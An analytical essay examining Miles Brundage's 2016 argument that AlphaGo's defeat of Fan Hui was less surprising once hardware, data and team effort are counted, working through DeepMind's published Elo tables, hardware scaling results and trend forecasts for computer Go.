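# Miles Brundage's 2016 argument that AlphaGo was less of a surprise once hardware and effort are counted

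## AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui and what Brundage argued

AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google acquired in 2014. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, becoming the first program to defeat a professional player on the full-sized board without a head start. Many researchers and Go players called the result sudden. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University's Consortium for Science, Policy, and Outcomes, argued in a February 2016 blog post, "AlphaGo and AI Progress", that it was somewhat less surprising than it looked, given the computing power, data and staff behind the program.

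In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the *Nature* paper that introduced AlphaGo, says that a typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with roughly 35 and 80 in chess. No program can try every continuation. A chess program can roughly judge who is ahead in an unfinished game by counting pieces, but Go has no such shortcut. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Go remained the best-known board game in which people still beat machines.

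### Computer Go before AlphaGo

Go programs were weak until about 2006, when researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which picks moves by exploring many possible continuations and averaging their results. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, recounts this history in the British Go Journal's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016). He notes that before MCTS, faster processors did little for the best programs because their algorithms did not scale, but afterwards more hardware made programs stronger.

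Progress first appeared in handicap games, in which the weaker side gets free stones at the start. In 2008 the program MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, beat a professional who had given it nine stones. By 2013 the two leading programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, were beating top professionals with handicaps of four and three stones, respectively. In even games, a strong amateur could still beat them. Go grades are called dan, and the amateur grades (1d to 7d) rank below the professional ones (1p to 9p). Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a German amateur 6-dan, won a match against Crazy Stone in 2014 and another against Zen in October 2015, the same month AlphaGo played Fan Hui. Each program won one game against him, by a point and a half.

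### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. The policy network proposes moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, until it picked the human expert's move 57% of the time, and then improved a copy by having it play earlier versions of itself. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play.

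During a game the search walks down the tree of possible moves again and again. At each step it takes the move with the largest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average result of the continuations already tried through a move, P is the probability the policy network gives that move, and N is the number of earlier visits to it. The bonus u directs the search first to moves that the network rates highly, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. At a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's output with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game, and passes the average back up the tree. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits. More computing power allows more of these walks per move, so the same program can play at very different strengths. DeepMind ran AlphaGo on a single machine and in a distributed version across many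 machines, and used the distributed version against Fan Hui.

### The match and the size of the jump

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, had won the European championship three years running. From 5 to 9 October 2015, he played one formal and one informal game a day against AlphaGo in London. The formal games gave each side an hour plus overtime, and the informal games had only 30-second periods. Both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count. AlphaGo won those 5–0, four of them by resignation, and won the informal games 3–2. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, together with the *Nature* paper.

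To compare players the paper uses Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two players gives the expected win rate:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

For a lead of 200 points, the formula gives a winning probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. The paper prints the formula with the exponential function instead of a power of ten, but its example, in which a 230-point lead gives 79%, only works with a power of ten. DeepMind anchored the scale to Fan Hui's existing rating and gave the programs about five seconds of computing time per move.

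| Player | Elo rating | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, distributed | 3140 | – |
| Fan Hui | 2908 | 2p |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 2890 | – |
| Crazy Stone | 1929 | 6d on KGS |
| Zen | 1888 | 6d on KGS |
| Pachi (open source) | 1298 | 2d on KGS |

Single-machine AlphaGo stood 961 Elo points above Crazy Stone, which implies a win rate of 99.6%. In DeepMind's tournament it won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and it still beat Crazy Stone 77% of the time after giving it four stones. Against Fan Hui, the ratings imply a win rate of 79% for the distributed version and 47% for the single-machine version. Brundage read the paper's chart as suggesting that Fan Hui might have won "at least some, if not all" of his games against the smaller version. The ratings fit "some" well, but they give him only about a 4% chance of winning all five games, though a rating based on ten games against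 one human could be far off.

People outside DeepMind reacted to different aspects of the win. Diamond called the strength of play a "large, sudden" leap (Taipei Times, 2016). Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, told Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, that "we did not expect this to happen so soon". Bart Selman, another AI researcher, was most interested in the method, and told Conn that it was a more significant advance for machine learning than Deep Blue. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was impressed but hesitated to rank the win beside Kasparov's defeat, since the best Go players were considerably stronger than Fan Hui.

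Estimates of how early the win came also varied. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a win over a professional was "at least a decade away". DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), gave a similar figure for beating an elite professional, a harder feat that AlphaGo had not yet achieved. Diamond had expected to wait at least five to ten years for a win at that level, according to the British Go Association's *Major Step Forward in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Chou Chun-hsun, a 9-dan professional and former world champion, had watched programs improve since 1998 but was still shocked. According to the European Go Federation's *In the “aftermath” of AlphaGo*, he had expected a defeat like Fan Hui's in 2020, which would make AlphaGo about four years early.

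### Brundage's argument

Brundage's post went up on his own site on 28 February 2016 at 03:31 GMT, which was still the evening of the 27th in Arizona. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, republished it on 8 March, the day before AlphaGo began its match with Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade. The post starts from the question of how large, sudden and significant the win over Fan Hui really was. It takes up hardware first, then data and effort, then the record of forecasts, and it closes with some general lessons and a projection for the coming match, in which Brundage gave AlphaGo "a very good chance". (AlphaGo won it 4–1.)

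Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Much of AlphaGo's strength came from hardware. The same program ranged from amateur to professional level depending on the machines it ran on, and the largest version used far more of them than any earlier Go program on record.
2. The data and the effort were unusual too. DeepMind had a large collection of expert games and a team of 15 to 20 people, where other programs had one or two.
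3. Nobody had measured expert opinion on computer Go properly. The well-known pessimists, such as Crazy Stone's author Rémi Coulom, did not speak for everyone, and expert intuition about AI has a poor record anyway.
4. The few people who had extrapolated the trend in numbers, such as Hiroshi Yamashita in 2011, came fairly close.
5. So one should be somewhat less surprised, and somewhat less impressed, than the headlines suggested.

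The first two premises concern how much of the jump to credit to new ideas. The third and fourth concern timing, and a reader can accept either pair without the other. The date of the win might have been foreseeable from the trend even if AlphaGo's algorithms turned out to explain nearly all of its strength. If hardware explained nearly all of it, the date could still have surprised everyone, because someone had to decide to spend that much on a board game. To connect the two pairs, Brundage must also assume that an observer could have foreseen the spending or at least allowed for it. He puts this mildly, writing that it "should always have been possible to anticipate some improvement" beyond a trend built on small teams and small machines.

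Brundage concludes that the wider context should make readers "at least slightly decrease" their assessment of the win's size, suddenness and significance. He thinks there was "probably some" gain over earlier programs on equal hardware, but says its size is unclear. Including newer programs missing from the *Nature* chart, such as Facebook's darkforest and an experimental version of Zen, would narrow AlphaGo's lead but "not eliminate it entirely". He grants that, judging by reported performance, the win may have come a few years early. He says it "isn't obvious" whether AlphaGo departed from the trend after allowing for hardware, data and effort, partly because hardly anyone was modeling such trends.

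That last admission rules out a stronger reading of the post, that AlphaGo was predictable. Showing that would require a forecast that used hardware, data and effort to arrive at roughly the right date, and Brundage's complaint is that nobody was making such forecasts. He invites the stronger reading once, when he calls the achievement impressive even if it "wasn't sudden or shocking", but his premises don't support that reading.

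Brundage's post also wrongly says that even without MCTS, AlphaGo outperformed every existing program that used it. In the *Nature* paper, the policy network playing alone, without search, has a rating of only 1517, about 400 points below Crazy Stone, although a copy improved by self-play beat the weaker Pachi in 85% of games. The version that surpassed all rivals, rated 2177, omitted the quick playouts but still used search. The mistake makes the networks look stronger than they were. Correcting it slightly strengthens his first premise, because AlphaGo needed search to pull ahead and the extra computing power goes to search.

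### Several states of the art

The post's underlying idea comes from *Modeling Progress in AI* (2016), a paper Brundage had presented two weeks earlier, on 13 February, at a workshop in Phoenix. He proposed tracking a separate "state of the art" for each level of resources, instead of the usual single record for the best result anyone has achieved. In machine vision, for example, an algorithm's performance on an ordinary consumer computer would be tracked separately from its performance on the world's largest cluster, and the lower figure may matter more for some purposes. Training data and human labor count as resources too. Brundage argued that, other things equal, a result shows more progress when it took less expert tuning to get.

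Brundage gave no formula, but his idea can be written as one. Let S(h, d, e, t) be the best performance anyone can reach at time t with hardware h, data d and effort e. A single record over time tracks S at whatever resources the latest winner had. Hardware-adjusted progress is the change in S between two dates with h held fixed. Distributed AlphaGo and Crazy Stone differ in all four quantities, so we cannot tell from the 1,211-point Elo gap between them how much came from better algorithms. In the post, Brundage calls these two distinct states of the art, one for a small team with little computing power and one for massive computing power and more than a dozen of the field's best researchers.

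Records of computer Go had this weakness. The chart in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* tracks the leading programs since 1989 by their public games against people, and its compiler warns that the hardware ranges from two-core laptops to AlphaGo's cluster. A trend line through the chart's points therefore reflects both better programs and more powerful hardware.

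Holding hardware fixed does not cleanly separate gains from hardware and gains from algorithms, however, because some software advances matter precisely by letting a program use more hardware, as *Modeling Progress in AI* notes. Between about 2000 and 2006, extra processing power did little for Go programs, and then MCTS made it useful. If AlphaGo's networks did the same, part of the apparent gain from hardware belongs to the algorithm, and a comparison on small machines would understate what DeepMind had achieved. The comparison also needs a measure of how well the older programs would have played with AlphaGo's resources. Brundage suggested scaling up Crazy Stone or the new Zen to a cluster comparable to AlphaGo's.

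## How much of AlphaGo's strength came from hardware

Brundage compared AlphaGo's hardware with that of other Go programs, and AlphaGo on a small machine with AlphaGo on a large one. His numbers come from the data tables that Silver and colleagues published with the *Nature* paper. Those tables show that computing power mattered, but that AlphaGo's networks and search account for more of its lead than he suggests.

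### The machines

AlphaGo ran its tree search and quick playouts on ordinary processors (CPUs) and its neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. The single-machine version had 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. The distributed version that played Fan Hui had 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, with one master machine that held the search tree and sent positions to the other machines for playouts and network evaluations.

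Brundage's post gives 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs instead. He says these are for the largest version DeepMind tested, but he also calls it "the massive cluster ultimately used", so a reader could easily conclude that it played Fan Hui. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) lists the same numbers, plus 48 of Google's own neural-network chips, for the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. The mix-up hardly matters for playing strength, because roughly 60% more hardware made no measurable difference. The largest version's rating of 3168 is only 28 points above that of the version that played Fan Hui, and it won 53% of the games between them, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 67%.

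The rival programs ran on much less hardware. Crazy Stone used 32 CPUs in DeepMind's tournament and Zen used 8, and neither used a GPU. Brundage looked briefly into what hardware other programs used and found none running on more than "36 or so CPUs". However, DeepMind gave every program except distributed AlphaGo a machine with identical specifications and chose the best configuration the program supported, and Zen could not use more than 8 CPUs.

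### Dividing the gap

Brundage pointed out that a version of AlphaGo with 48 CPUs and a single GPU would be "only slightly higher" than Crazy Stone and Zen. Its rating can be used to split the 1,211-point gap between Crazy Stone and distributed AlphaGo into steps.

| Step | Elo ratings | Gain | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone to AlphaGo with 1 GPU | 1929 to 2181 | 252 | 21% |
| AlphaGo with 1 GPU to 8 GPUs | 2181 to 2890 | 709 | 59% |
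| AlphaGo with 8 GPUs to the distributed version | 2890 to 3140 | 250 | 21% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) If the first step measures better algorithms and the other two measure hardware, then hardware accounts for 959 points, or 79% of the gap. This is the best case for Brundage's claim, but "only slightly" is still an understatement, since a lead of 252 points means winning 81% of games against Crazy Stone. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with roughly one amateur grade on KGS.

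The first step also mixes two experiments. Crazy Stone's rating comes from a tournament with five seconds per move, while the one-GPU version's comes from a separate study of hardware scaling, with two seconds. The 8-GPU version is rated 2890 in both and the distributed version 3140 in both, although a program normally plays better with more time. DeepMind probably calculated one rating for each version and put all the results on a single scale. If so, the scaling study measured the gap between the one-GPU and 8-GPU versions only at two seconds a move, and the gap at five seconds is unknown.

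(Neither setting matches the games against Fan Hui, which had longer time limits. DeepMind ignored that difference when it added those games to the ratings.)

### Why one GPU is a poor baseline

The missing measurement matters because of what happened when DeepMind added GPUs to the single machine:

| GPUs (all with 48 CPUs) | Elo rating | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2181 | – |
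| 2 | 2738 | 557 |
| 4 | 2850 | 112 |
| 8 | 2890 | 40 |

The second GPU added 557 points, and the next six together added 152. AlphaGo was running 40 search threads in parallel, and a single GPU apparently could not keep up with the positions they produced for the networks to evaluate. In the standard 8-GPU version, DeepMind assigned two GPUs to the policy network and six to the value network.

Starting the division from two GPUs instead of one changes the result from mostly hardware to mostly software. The step from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo grows to 809 points, or 67% of the gap, and the hardware steps shrink to 402 points, or 33%. Thinking time is another reason to doubt the one-GPU baseline. One GPU working for five seconds can evaluate more positions than two GPUs working for two seconds, so in the main tournament the one-GPU version might have scored much closer to 2738 than to 2181.

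Brundage also wrote that hardware alone took AlphaGo from a rating of about 2200 to well over 3000, from amateur to professional level. The bottom of that range consists of two severely limited versions. One had a single GPU, and the other, rated 2203, had all 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs but only one search thread, so most of the hardware went unused. AlphaGo gained 430 points, a little under two KGS grades, between the version with 2 GPUs and the one with 280 GPUs and 40 times as many CPUs.

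The last step, from one machine to the cluster, may have added less strength than the ratings suggest. Distributed AlphaGo won 77% of its games against the 8-GPU version, which corresponds to a gap of 210 points rather than the 250 in the ratings. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, put the win rate at about 75%, or 191 points, and the book *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the gain as around 200. DeepMind used 25 times as many CPUs and 22 times as many GPUs to get this gain, so each doubling of the hardware added about 45 to 55 points. The cluster gave AlphaGo a useful margin against a professional whose rating was almost the same as the single machine's, but it accounts for no more than about a fifth of the lead over Crazy Stone.

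### What Crazy Stone could have done with a cluster

Any such division also depends on the order of the steps. The table changes the program first, on a small machine, and then adds hardware. One could equally add the hardware first. Writing S for the rating of a program on a given machine, the total gap is then

[S(Crazy Stone, cluster) − S(Crazy Stone, small machine)] + [S(AlphaGo, cluster) − S(Crazy Stone, cluster)].

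The first bracket is how much the hardware would have improved the old program. The two orders can give different shares because the effects of hardware and algorithms may not simply add up. AlphaGo's networks can use GPUs but Crazy Stone could not, so it would have left all 176 GPUs in DeepMind's cluster idle. Nobody ran Crazy Stone on the cluster, so S(Crazy Stone, cluster) is unknown.

DeepMind ran close to the opposite experiment by switching off parts of AlphaGo on a single machine. With both networks off, AlphaGo was an ordinary tree search with playouts, running on 48 CPUs. Its rating was 1457, which was 472 points below Crazy Stone, a program running on fewer CPUs. With both networks on, AlphaGo reached 2890 on the same machine.

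| Version on the single machine, 5 seconds per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Search with playouts only | 1457 |
| Search with playouts and value network | 2077 |
| Search with playouts and policy network | 2416 |
| Search with playouts and both networks | 2890 |

The networks therefore added 1,433 points, more than the whole gap between Crazy Stone and the distributed version. This gain depended on both the algorithm and the GPUs, since the networks needed the GPUs to run at a useful speed and the GPUs did nothing for AlphaGo without the networks.

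Katja Grace had faced the same problem in a 2013 report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which covered Go and chess among other fields. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, describe her method for the two games. She used published results to estimate how many Elo points a doubling of hardware was worth, and credited to software whatever Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of chips, did not explain:

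software gain = total gain − (points per doubling × number of doublings).

Grace found that, over several decades and across the fields she studied, gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Hernandez and Brown caution that the estimates required a lot of judgment, and Grace called them optimistic, partly because fields with fast progress attract more attention. The early Go data are also weak. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites a warning from the Go programmer David Fotland that programs rarely played in human tournaments in those years and so had no proper ratings.

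Her method requires an estimate of how much Go programs improve with computing power. In 104 observations since 1990, Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more Elo points, or about 74 per doubling. AlphaGo's cluster had 1,202 CPUs and Crazy Stone had 32, a difference of 5.2 doublings, or 387 points at that rate. Hardware would then explain 32% of the gap between the two programs, and software the other 68%.

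This estimate counts only CPUs. If the GPUs made the cluster 1,000 times as powerful as Crazy Stone's machine, the same rate would attribute 738 points, or 61%, to hardware. Hardware's share therefore varies from a third to well over half depending on how one counts chips that the older program could not use, and Grace's method has no rule for counting them.

The rate of 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power is probably too high for this purpose. Programmers improved their algorithms over the same decades in which computers got faster, and Thompson and colleagues relate strength to computing power alone, so their rate includes some of the gains from better algorithms. They respond that experiments within each field have already shown that more computing improves performance, but this doesn't establish that the effect is as large as 246 points. In Go, computing power explained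 only 49% of the variation in strength, compared with 88% in chess. When AlphaGo moved from one machine to the cluster, it gained about 180 points per tenfold increase, even using the higher estimate of 250 points for its total gain.

In 2008, the Go program MoGo ran on 800 processor cores of a supercomputer and still took a nine-stone handicap against a professional. Crazy Stone in 2015 was a much better program, so MoGo's result doesn't settle how Crazy Stone would have done on a cluster. Still, MoGo's developers had tried brute force on Go before DeepMind, with modest results.

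### Rivals that already had neural networks

Brundage thought the best comparison would be with darkfmcts3, a Facebook program that combined a policy network with tree search, running on hardware equivalent to AlphaGo's. He could not make this comparison because the two programs used different mixes of CPUs and GPUs and Facebook had taken darkfmcts3 offline. He reported that its biggest version used 64 GPUs and 8 CPUs. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, confirm the 64 GPUs for the version that came third in a January 2016 tournament on KGS, but do not mention 8 CPUs. They list one Intel Xeon processor and 44 GPUs for the regular version, which took 13 seconds per move.

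That version held a rank of 5d on KGS, which Tian and Zhu considered level with Zen and Crazy Stone. Darkfmcts3 had more than five times as many GPUs as single-machine AlphaGo and more than twice the thinking time, but was still roughly a thousand Elo points weaker. AlphaGo had far more CPUs for its playouts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GPUs. Still, it is evidence against the idea that a rival mainly lacked GPUs.

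Facebook's policy network predicted moves at least as well as AlphaGo's. It matched the human player's choice 57.1% of the time on games from KGS, while the network that AlphaGo used in play scored 55.4% on DeepMind's own sample of KGS games. The programs used these predictions differently. Facebook's program had no value network, and its search waited for the policy network at each new position, which Tian and Zhu describe as much slower than letting the search run ahead. The search then considered only the network's top three to five moves and did not use the network's probabilities to choose among them. AlphaGo without its value network was still rated 2416, nearly 500 points above Crazy Stone, so the design of the search probably mattered as well as the value network.

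The other recent program in Brundage's post was Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen that briefly reached 7d on KGS in January 2016, reportedly because its programmers had added neural networks. Zen19X was one KGS grade above the older Zen, which was rated 1888. Counting that grade as 230 points puts Zen19X at about 2120, close to AlphaGo with one GPU, as Brundage suspected. Single-machine AlphaGo's lead over its nearest rival would then fall from 961 points to about 770. The conversion is crude, since a rank held briefly on a public server is not a tournament rating, but the result fits Brundage's statement that newer programs would narrow the lead without removing it.

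These programs do support a different part of his case, because other teams were already combining neural networks with tree search and getting stronger within months. When KGS began ranking Tian and Zhu's first network in late November 2015, it played without any search and ranked around the border between 1-kyu (the grade just below 1d) and 1d. The improved network reached 3d, and adding search brought it to 5d. DeepMind was ahead of an existing trend in methods, though its lead was too large to attribute to its GPUs.

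### Stronger play on a smaller machine

In the next two years DeepMind reduced AlphaGo's playing hardware, and the program got much stronger. AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. Andy Okun, reporting from the match, relayed David Silver's statement that this version needed a tenth of the computation of the one that had beaten Lee Sedol. It ran on a single machine with one tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip Google designed for neural networks. DeepMind later said that both Master and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used four TPUs. Four is closer to Silver's "one tenth" if the version that beat Lee Sedol used the 48 TPUs that Thompson and colleagues list.

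AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. It won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and 89 of 100 against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, according to cp4space's *AlphaGo Zero*. An 89% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 363 Elo points.

By Brundage's standard, this is the clearest kind of hardware-adjusted progress, since the program became stronger while using less computing power to play. It also shows that play at the very top did not require a cluster. But the single machine used in 2017 was still powerful. Thompson and colleagues note that a TPU contains about 65,000 multiplying units, so the machine was not comparable to a desktop computer or to the 8-GPU machine of 2015. These results also came after the win over Fan Hui, so they show that DeepMind soon found better algorithms, but not how much of the October 2015 program's strength was due to its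 algorithms.

They also leave out training. A program can play well on a small machine because its developers used a lot of computing power to train it. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found that extra computing power during training could replace computing power during play, and vice versa, according to a simple rule. It tested this in Hex, a simpler board game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. AlphaGo Master is another example, since DeepMind trained its networks on games that earlier versions had played against themselves. AlphaGo Zero took 40 days to train on state-of-the-art hardware, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019).

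Better methods later also reduced the computation needed for training. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, presented KataGo, which learned from self-play with a fiftieth of the computation of comparable methods. In 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, it surpassed ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that had needed thousands of GPUs for two weeks.

DeepMind trained the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui on 50 GPUs. Training the policy network on human games took about three weeks, improving it through self-play took another day, and training the value network took a week. That comes to roughly 1,450 GPU-days, not counting the computation needed to generate the 30 million self-play games used to train the value network. Tian and Zhu trained their network on four GPUs in around two weeks, or 56 GPU-days. Every version of AlphaGo in DeepMind's study of hardware scaling, including the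 one with a single GPU, played with networks from the 50-GPU training run. AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone on a small machine therefore includes the benefit of that earlier computation, which can't be separated from the benefit of better algorithms using the published ratings.

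## Whether the win could have been forecast

AlphaGo's win might have arrived roughly when a careful observer would have expected it, whatever share of its strength came from hardware. The common view in early 2016 was that the win came about ten years early, and Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had told *Wired* that such a win was about ten years away. Brundage replied that he knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on computer Go, that some experts had been more optimistic, and that the few people who had extrapolated the trend quantitatively "weren't that far off".

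### What experts expected

Michael Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage at a conference in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Alex Champandard, a game-AI specialist, recalled that experts at one gathering generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress. Brundage added that he and others had called Coulom's pessimism unjustified well before DeepMind announced the win.

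These examples show that experts disagreed, which is enough to rebut the claim that nobody thought the win was close, but they are weak evidence about when it would happen. Bowling gave only an upper limit, so a win at any time before 2020 would have fit. The experts Champandard described gave no date, and even Coulom could have agreed that Google's involvement would help. Brundage also reported both remarks after the win, when he was looking for optimists. He complained that the pessimistic claims came from "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls", but his own sample has the same fault.

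Jon Diamond and Chou Chun-hsun had expected the win to take several more years. Four months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, an amateur 2-dan in the forum thread *when do you think computers 9 dan?* (2015) guessed 2030 if a breakthrough came soon and 2100 if it didn't. None of them expected a win in 2015, but among the specialists, a forecast of ten more years was at the pessimistic end.

They were also predicting different events. Bowling predicted superhuman play, which AlphaGo did not demonstrate by beating Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional. Someone who expected superhuman programs by 2020 would have expected a program to beat Fan Hui before then, so Bowling was more optimistic than his five-year forecast suggests.

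Brundage also gave expert surprise little weight, because quantitative forecasts of technology generally beat intuitive ones. He had made the general case in *Modeling Progress in AI*, noting that people often extrapolate progress in other technologies with some success. If he is right, Bowling's estimate deserves no more trust than Coulom's, and the case that the win was foreseeable depends on the numerical forecasts.

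### Yamashita's line and others

Brundage's post describes only one numerical forecast, by the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita. In 2011 Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would become superhuman in four years, in 2015. Brundage links to a document in the American Go Association's *Bob High Memorial Library*. The library hosts *A Time Line of Supercomputer Go*, a history by the Go writer Peter Shotwell, and Laird (2011) announced a new version of it that October in *Shotwell Updates Computer Coverage, Challenges Kissinger*. Brundage's post gives Yamashita's result but not how he measured strength, which years he used or how large an error he allowed for.

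Brundage judged the forecast to be one year off. But he wrote before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, when nobody outside DeepMind could know whether it was superhuman. The forecast was about a year early if measured against the Lee Sedol match of March 2016, and about two years early if measured against Ke Jie's defeat in May 2017. Either error is small compared with the decade that DeepMind's paper mentions.

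One good forecast is less impressive if other people, using equally reasonable methods, would have got very different dates. Published results from the period make it possible to check. If a program has strength r₀ at time t₀ and r₁ at time t₁, a straight line through the two points reaches a target R at

t₁ + (R − r₁) × (t₁ − t₀) / (r₁ − r₀).

One possible measure is the Go program Zen's rank on the KGS server. According to the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, in August 2010 Zen became the first program to hold 3d consistently, and it reached 5d less than a year later. A follow-up thread, *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), reports it at 6d in March 2012, and it was still 6d in DeepMind's tournament. Computer-go.info treats a 9-dan professional as equal to an amateur 9-dan, so 9d can serve as the target.

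Another measure of progress is the handicap a program needs to beat a professional, with the target being zero, an even game. The starting point is MoGo's 2008 win with a nine-stone handicap. In March 2012, Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, with four stones, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012).

| Measure | Points on the line | Gain per year | Reaches the target |
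|---|---|---|---|
| Handicap | 9 stones in 2008, 4 in March 2012 | 1.4 stones | early 2015 |
| KGS rank | 3d in August 2010, 6d in March 2012 | 1.9 grades | October 2013 |
| KGS rank | 3d in August 2010, 6d in January 2015 | 0.7 grades | mid-2019 |
| KGS rank | 6d in March 2012, 6d in January 2015 | 0 | never |

The handicap line gives almost the same date as Yamashita's forecast. The other lines give dates ranging from two and a half years before the Lee Sedol match to never, and nothing known in advance made the handicap line the obvious choice. The data points are also uncertain. Zen played on KGS under several accounts with different ranks, and in October 2011 Laird listed it at 4d, one grade lower than the forum had months earlier. MoGo had beaten a top professional with a handicap of only seven stones, but one of its developers told Shotwell (*2010 Super Computer Go*, 2010) that nobody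 had reproduced the result and that seven stones was probably still too few.

None of these lines accounts for changes in hardware. MoGo used a supercomputer for its nine-stone win, while Zen beat Takemiya on four PCs with a total of 26 processor cores. On equal hardware, the improvement between 2008 and 2012 would therefore look even faster, and a line adjusted for hardware would cross before 2015.

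Bob Hearn, a researcher at Dartmouth College, got a much later date by extrapolation. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, a mailing-list post written after Monte Carlo methods had reached Go, he calculated that a program would need another 32 years to beat any professional in an even game. He assumed that the Monte Carlo technique itself would not improve, and thought that improvements might cut the wait by a decade, which would put the win in the late 2020s at the earliest. The result surprised Hearn, because ten years seemed intuitively reasonable to him. His intuition was much closer than his model, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Brundage's general rule.

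### The slowdown before AlphaGo

Brundage conceded that the trend in the highest KGS rank had slowed, and that Yamashita would probably have revised his forecast if he had repeated it a year before Brundage's post. A lecture from the University of Alberta (2017) puts programs at about 5 to 6 dan by the end of 2015, still three or four stones below the best humans. In 2014 Crazy Stone needed four stones to beat the top professional Yoda Norimoto, and *computer go adventures* notes that the handicap was the same the year before. Yoda beat Zen at that handicap.

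A 2012 thread about Zen's 6d rank included a poll on when a program would hold 7d consistently. Of the 27 voters, 22 chose a time within two years. Nobody chose three to five years, which turned out to be correct. An experimental version of Zen reached 7d in January 2016, but only briefly. Enthusiasts who assumed that recent progress would continue were too optimistic about ordinary programs, a few years before AlphaGo surprised experts by being stronger than they expected.

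Brundage doubted that an updated forecast would have put superhuman Go ten or more years away, though he said he had not looked closely. Extending the line from 2010 to 2015 gives a date of 2019, which supports his doubt and fits his concession that AlphaGo may have been "a few years ahead of schedule". A forecaster who gave more weight to the three flat years would have had no basis for naming a date.

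Brundage also pointed to a burst of progress "in the weeks leading up to AlphaGo's victory", meaning the gains made by Facebook's program and the experimental Zen between November 2015 and January 2016. Those gains came before DeepMind announced the win but after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui in October, so forecasters couldn't have used them to predict the match. The first work on neural networks for Go, which Computer-go.info dates to late 2014, came early enough to use.

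*CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) charts the best ratings on CGOS, a server where Go programs play each other. Yamashita described slow progress from 2006 to 2012 and then a "big jump" on the full-sized board when deep learning arrived in 2016. CGOS was offline from 2012 to 2015, so the chart has no data for the years just before the jump. If progress did stall and then jump, a steady trend projected from 2011 got the date roughly right because it missed both the slowdown and the jump, and the two errors canceled out.

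Other programs improved quickly after AlphaGo, but their progress can't show when a win would have come without DeepMind. In mid-2016, the forum user Uberdude reported in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* that Zen had beaten a 6-dan professional with a two-stone handicap, a first for a commercial program. By September, a version called Deep Zen Go had reached 9d on KGS. The American Go E-Journal's *Computer Go/AI* (2016) says Deep Zen Go used the same deep learning system as AlphaGo, so its developers were partly following DeepMind's published design.

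### What Brundage had predicted

Before the match, on 6 January 2015, Brundage tweeted that DeepMind would "prob make some big progress on Go" in 2015 or 2016. He later explained that a paper by Chris Maddison and colleagues, some of them at DeepMind, had prompted the forecast. Their early results, from late 2014, suggested to him that deep learning could help a lot with Go and that DeepMind might keep working on it.

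This prediction is better evidence that the win was foreseeable than the recalled conversations are, because it is dated, public and correct about the company and the period. It also shows that someone could anticipate DeepMind's involvement from a published paper. But "big progress" is vague, and a program two grades stronger than Zen would have fulfilled the prediction while still being far weaker than a professional. Brundage also made several other predictions about DeepMind that week. He expected an impressive demonstration of learning in a 3D world in 2015, and judged that it came in early 2016. He called his forecast about which generation of video games DeepMind would master "misguided and vague". He found these old forecasts in January 2017 by searching his tweets for words such as "predict" and "expect", and left out some that he considered too vague or uninteresting.

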